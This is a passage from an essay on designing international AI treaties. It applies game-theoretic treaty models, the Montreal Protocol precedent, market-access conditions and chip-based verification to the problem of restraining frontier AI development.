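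Downs and colleagues reply that states choose which treaties to make, and may comply without penalties because they avoid treaties they would be tempted to break. They imagine a school board member who finds that an orchestra plays as accurately as ever after losing most of its rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

They illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If one breaks an agreement to cut them, the other responds by raising its own. A threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. But even a threat to retaliate for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because as cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement.

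Trade policy followed this pattern. Under the old world trade rules, a government could block a ruling against itself. When governments agreed to open their markets further in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some deep arms reductions around the end of the Cold War had little enforcement, but point out that the Soviet Union's collapse had changed what the parties wanted.

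By this reasoning, governments have achieved little by keeping to the New Delhi declaration, since it requires nothing of them. However, Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether states must choose between a large membership and a deep agreement.

### A treaty among 100 identical states

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) gives a reason to expect the trade-off. Its model is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each state does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if none do.

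Suppose that there are 100 identical states, and that each can restrain itself, for example by not allowing anyone to train AI models above a certain size. Restraint costs a state 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If *z* states restrain themselves:

- each of those states gets *z* − 3.5;
- every other state gets *z*.

A state that acted alone would give up 3.5 to gain 1, so none does. If all 100 acted, each would have a net gain of 96.5, so the states have a strong reason to make a treaty. Barrett assumes that treaty members choose what is best for them as a group and always keep their word, but that any state is free to stay out.

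| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get | Is the treaty stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, because restraint would leave each with −0.5 and they do not attempt it | 0 | No, a fourth state would gain by joining |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0, because the other three would give up | Yes |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4, because the other four would carry on | No |
| 100 | 96.5 | 99, because the other 99 would carry on | No |

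The treaty settles at four members because if one leaves, the other three abandon their restraint and the leaver loses its gain of 0.5. A fifth member would do better to leave, since the other four would keep up their restraint and it would benefit without restraining itself. With four members, each member gains 0.5 and each of the 96 outsiders gains 4, for a total of 386. Full cooperation would have brought 9,650.

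The number four depends on the figures chosen. In general, the stable number is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit to each state. If the cost rises to 99.5, all 100 states join, because restraint leaves them better off only if every state takes part, but each gains just 0.5. Barrett concludes that a treaty of this kind can keep nearly every state as a member only when there is little to gain from it.

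The limit is still four when governments meet year after year and can retaliate. In theory, all 100 would restrain themselves if a single violation ended everyone's restraint for ever, but that threat isn't credible, because after a violation all of them would prefer to start again. A milder punishment is for the others to suspend their restraint for one period while the offender makes amends by restraining itself alone. Each of the others then gets 1. Forgiving the offender would give each of them 0.5 in a group of four, so they punish, but 1.5 in a group of five, so they forgive and the threat fails.

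### How to bring in the other 96

One remedy is to penalize states outside the treaty. Once a treaty has at least five members, a state that leaves saves 3.5 but loses the benefit of 1 from its own restraint, for a net gain of 2.5. A penalty of 2.5 cancels this gain, whether the treaty has ten members or a hundred. With all 100 states inside, for example, a state that left would get 99 − 2.5 = 96.5, the same as if it stayed, and any larger penalty would leave it worse off than staying.

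A small treaty may be unable to impose a large enough penalty, however. Suppose the penalty is a refusal to trade, and each member's refusal costs an outsider 0.05. Four members can inflict a loss of only 0.2, which is far too little. Fifty can inflict 2.5, enough to give every remaining state a reason to join, but reaching fifty is difficult. Members must also be willing to bear their own losses from refusing to trade, which this example leaves out.

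Another remedy is a rule that the treaty starts only when all 100 states have joined. Each state then chooses between 96.5 with the treaty and 0 without it, so all of them join if they believe the rule. But if 99 join and one refuses, the 99 can either keep the rule and get nothing or drop it and get 95.5 each. They would drop it, and the state that refused would get 99. Any state that foresees this has a reason to hold out. The threat to abandon the treaty is believable only in a group of four, where the remaining three would do better without a treaty.

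Many treaties require a minimum number of ratifications before they take effect, but most eventually attract more members than the minimum. Barrett infers that these clauses mainly help states move together and do little to stop them from staying out.

### If only two states have anything to restrain

Frontier AI does not fit a model of identical states. If two of the 100 states hosted all the frontier developers, a treaty among the other 98 would not stop any frontier training runs, because those states would have nothing to restrain.

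The two hosts would not reach an agreement by themselves either. If both restrained their developers, each would get 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. The other 98 would gain 2 each, or 196 in total, and could pay each host 2.5 at a cost of about 0.05 apiece. Each host would then end up with 1 and gain nothing by ending its restraint. A penalty of 2.5 would also keep both hosts restraining their developers, but it would leave them at −1.5, worse off than without a treaty, so they would have reason to resist it.

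Payments are easier to justify arithmetically than to arrange politically. The United States and China have the world's two largest economies, and few governments would send them money for holding back. Each of the 98 would also prefer the others to pay. The 98 could more realistically offer or withhold other things, such as access to their customers or supplies of chip-making equipment.

The hosts' own view of the race also matters. In the example, restraint has the same downside whatever the rival does. But when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, it argued that stopping has the greatest downside when competitors carry on. Barrett allows for a version of this, in which a state benefits more from others' restraint if it also restrains itself. Fewer states then need to join before the group gains from restraint, though each still does better by leaving restraint to the others. If the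 effect were stronger than Barrett assumes, each host would want to stop once it was sure the other had stopped. The hosts would then need proof of each other's conduct, but not penalties.

If each government would rather use the other's pause to pull ahead, proof that the other has paused is not enough. The American treasury secretary insisted in Shenzhen that American companies must keep their lead, which suggests that the American government, at least, still has this preference. Much of the disagreement between Downs and colleagues and the managerial school is about whether governments are usually in this situation.

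### How the Montreal Protocol combined the two

The Montreal Protocol set deadlines for limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it on the day it opened for signature in 1987, and every UN member has since joined.

Members of the Montreal Protocol penalized non-members by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. They stopped importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and later stopped exporting to them. The restrictions also covered products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid them by proving that it met the Protocol's requirements. Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with deterring states from staying out. The restrictions also discouraged companies from moving production to countries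 outside the treaty. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, agreed ten years later and similar in several ways, had no such penalty.

Members also gave developing countries ten extra years to make their cuts, and from 1990 a fund paid for by industrial countries covered much of the cost. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that, in general, a single agreement wastes incentives by offering the same terms to states with very different costs, while separate deals take more negotiating. The ozone fund was a compromise because it paid for individual projects within one treaty.

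The limits became stricter over time. At first, industrial countries had to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. A two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds every member without further ratification. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, a single party can block any amendment.

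The treaty also could not take effect until states accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. A similar rule for an AI treaty could count computing power. It would prevent the treaty from starting without the states that matter, but it would also give a veto to the United States, which has most of that power.

It is less certain that the Protocol made the leading producers do anything difficult. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts came before ratification, and cite research suggesting that the treaty recorded what polluters were ready to do voluntarily. Barrett partly agrees, arguing that the benefits of a ban so far exceeded its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. The trade limits and aid were mainly needed to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving there.

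The Protocol is therefore good evidence that a core group of willing states can bring the rest of the world into a treaty. It is weaker evidence that other states can bring in a core group that is unwilling, which an AI treaty would require for as long as the United States opposed international rules.

The Protocol also dealt with an easier subject. Its scope was clearly defined, which Velasco and colleagues consider part of the reason for its success, and chemical companies could replace CFCs with other products. A requirement to add safeguards to an AI model is similar in that the company still has something to sell, but a requirement to stop training leaves it without a substitute.

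### Macron's condition for entering a market

The closest recent equivalent to Montreal's trade limits is President Macron's proposal at Bridgetown to make companies accept the Paris Call's principles before entering a market. He said in a message reported by the news agency dpa-AFX that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call by then.

His condition would apply to companies. One advantage over a penalty on states is that an American developer could accept the terms even if its government rejected them, so the proposal would not have to wait for the US Senate's approval. Similarly, a country outside the Montreal Protocol could escape the trade limits by meeting the standard.

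Whether the threat worked would depend on whether a company would lose more by refusing than by complying. Suppose that a developer earns $2 billion a year in the participating countries. It would probably accept outside testing that cost $100 million, but probably not a year's delay to its best model that cost it $3 billion in business elsewhere. Countries can thus use market access to secure testing and incident reports more easily than a halt to development.

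The Paris Call's principles are a weak point because they contain no shared limit on risk that a regulator could check, whereas a customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator. If companies only had to sign, most would do so and change little, which is the kind of compliance that Downs and colleagues warn against. Governments would first have to turn the principles into definite requirements, such as having a qualified outsider test a model's ability to assist with cyber attacks before anyone sells it.

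France could not impose the condition alone either. The EU regulates the sale of AI models across its single market, so other EU governments would have to agree. WTO rules generally prevent countries from treating foreign companies worse than their own, so Mistral AI would have to meet the same conditions as OpenAI. The United States could also retaliate, as Trump threatened to do over France's tax on technology companies.

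Eighteen governments are a start, but in the earlier example the penalty was large enough only with fifty members. The size of the members' markets matters more here than their number, so the proposal would be much stronger with the whole EU, Japan, India and the UK than with twenty more small economies. Macron has argued for the proposal, but no government has yet announced a law to put it into effect.

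### Can wide talks prepare for strict rules?

Several scholars think the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules is weaker than it looks. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that for many problems it disappears if members may set their policies at different levels. The trade-off rests on the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy, in which case each reluctant newcomer lowers the standard for everyone.

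An AI treaty could offer its members different levels of obligation. States that host frontier developers might have to test models before release, while others would promise only to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Kenya could then join without weakening the rules for developers in California. But this would not help if the states that host those developers chose the lowest level.

The trade-off may also fade over time. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that it is present when a large group negotiates its first trade agreement, because the members want different things. They expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. If AI agreements followed the same course, a vague early text would be less worrying, provided more precise ones came later.

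Advocates of wide forums say that strict rules depend on such forums. The World Internet Conference argues in its report that AI's risks cross borders too easily for any one country or region to contain, so states need widely accepted standards and mutual trust. Some of this groundwork, such as a shared definition of a serious incident, is necessary however a forum is designed, and a state that had no part in writing the definition has less reason to use it.

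Such preparation has had mixed results. The Vienna Convention of 1985 dealt with research and information on the ozone layer and set no limits on chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol, which did set limits, followed two and a half years later. The UN climate convention of 1992 led to binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but the United States did not ratify the protocol and Canada later withdrew. General talks can help states prepare strict rules, but they do not create the incentive to accept them.

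The AI summits after Seoul dropped the work on risk thresholds, so the wide forums have not become more precise with practice. The most useful technical agreement so far, on how to test models, has come from the small network of AI safety institutes. Costa Rica's proposal for shared terms and comparable test records would give the UN Dialogue a chance to reach a similar agreement among a larger group.

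### Designs for an AI agreement

Proposals for strict rules on AI mostly follow one of three models.

| Design | Precedent | How the rules become strict | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group that later opens | The European Union | Founders set the rules, and newcomers must accept them | The most willing states host few frontier developers |
| A framework convention with protocols | The ozone treaties of 1985 and 1987 | A general text comes first, and willing states add limits | The leading states may not join the protocols |
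| An international inspection agency | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspectors check a standard in return for access to technology | The leading states would have to admit inspectors |

The choice of founders is crucial when a small group sets the rules and admits other states later. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) proposes admitting states in sequence according to their preferences, so that a reluctant state cannot dilute the rules at the start and must later decide whether to accept them as they are. The paper finds that this greatly reduces the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules, and compares its argument with the history of the EU and twenty environmental agreements.

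Velasco and colleagues would choose the core of the AI summit series mainly by capability. They compare four ways of selecting participants.

| Who takes part | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Guests chosen by the host | Quick, and suited to the agenda | Attendance varies, and the host may appear to have favourites |
| Members who meet fixed criteria | Continuity, and a clear way for others to qualify | Powerful states may dominate, and fair criteria are hard to agree on |
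| A permanent core and invited guests | Continuity with a wider range of views | Tension between the core and the guests |
| Every country | Broad legitimacy | Slow decisions and weaker results |

One proposal is to have two tracks. A core group would deal with the governance of advanced AI, and a wider group would discuss how to use AI in the public interest. Criteria for the core group could include a country's AI capabilities, its authority over leading developers, its experts and its regulations. The suggested list of 15 countries and the EU includes the United States, China and India, but no country from Africa or Latin America.

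A core of willing states could agree on strict rules, but those states host few AI developers. A core of states with strong AI capabilities would include the governments that have blocked or weakened earlier texts. Under the two-track plan, countries outside the core would discuss AI's benefits while those inside decided how to handle its dangers, an arrangement Barbados objected to.

A framework convention with protocols lets nearly every state join the general text while a smaller number accept limits, which fits Gilligan's point about different levels. The Council of Europe's convention already allows for further agreements on specific issues, and one of these could cover frontier models. Only the states that wanted such an agreement would need to consent to it, whereas any party can block a protocol under the conventional weapons treaty. The risk is that governments will settle for the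 general text and never write the protocols.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers open only selected civilian sites, and do so voluntarily. An AI inspection agency would have to begin with the most advanced states, because developers train frontier models there. Most comparisons with the IAEA leave out this difference.

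Belfield's proposed agency would set safeguards and share research and benefits, and his ban on chip imports would penalize countries that don't join. He notes that the supply of these chips is easier to control than nuclear technology, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each item on the nuclear export lists has between 6 and 59.

The penalty would still do little to restrain the two states that matter most. The United States would be the main enforcer and is unlikely to cut off its own companies. China already faces American limits on chips, so the threat has lost some of its force, although an offer to relax the limits could serve as a reward. The World Internet Conference report objects to such controls altogether, saying they have not stopped AI from spreading and leave less room for cooperation.

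### What inspectors could check

Barrett assumes in his model that everyone can see which states are restraining themselves. If inspectors detect only half of all violations, the penalty has to double from 2.5 to 5 to have the same effect. Poor verification therefore makes a treaty harder to enforce, and it makes honest members suspect one another.

Downs and colleagues discuss how governments solved a similar problem with oil tankers. For more than twenty years, tankers could legally discharge only a little oil at sea, but nobody could watch them there, and many discharged far more. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that ships would no longer mix it with oil. Ships could not avoid ports, where inspectors could see whether they had the tanks and detain those that did not. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became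 almost perfect.

In AI, the visible objects are chips and data centres. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique number and auditing where it is. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would answer too late. The auditors would learn nothing about the computation itself, which might make the method acceptable to a company or a rival government.

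His scheme assumes that frontier models will continue to need huge concentrations of computing power. He accepts that it would be much less useful if developers found far more efficient methods or spread their training over many sites. Counting chips also cannot show whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, because that requires testing the model itself.

A limit on the size of training runs would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on what a model can do, although a model's abilities are more closely tied to the danger. Inspectors could use the chip records to find large training runs and then test the resulting models, if the developer or its government gave them access.
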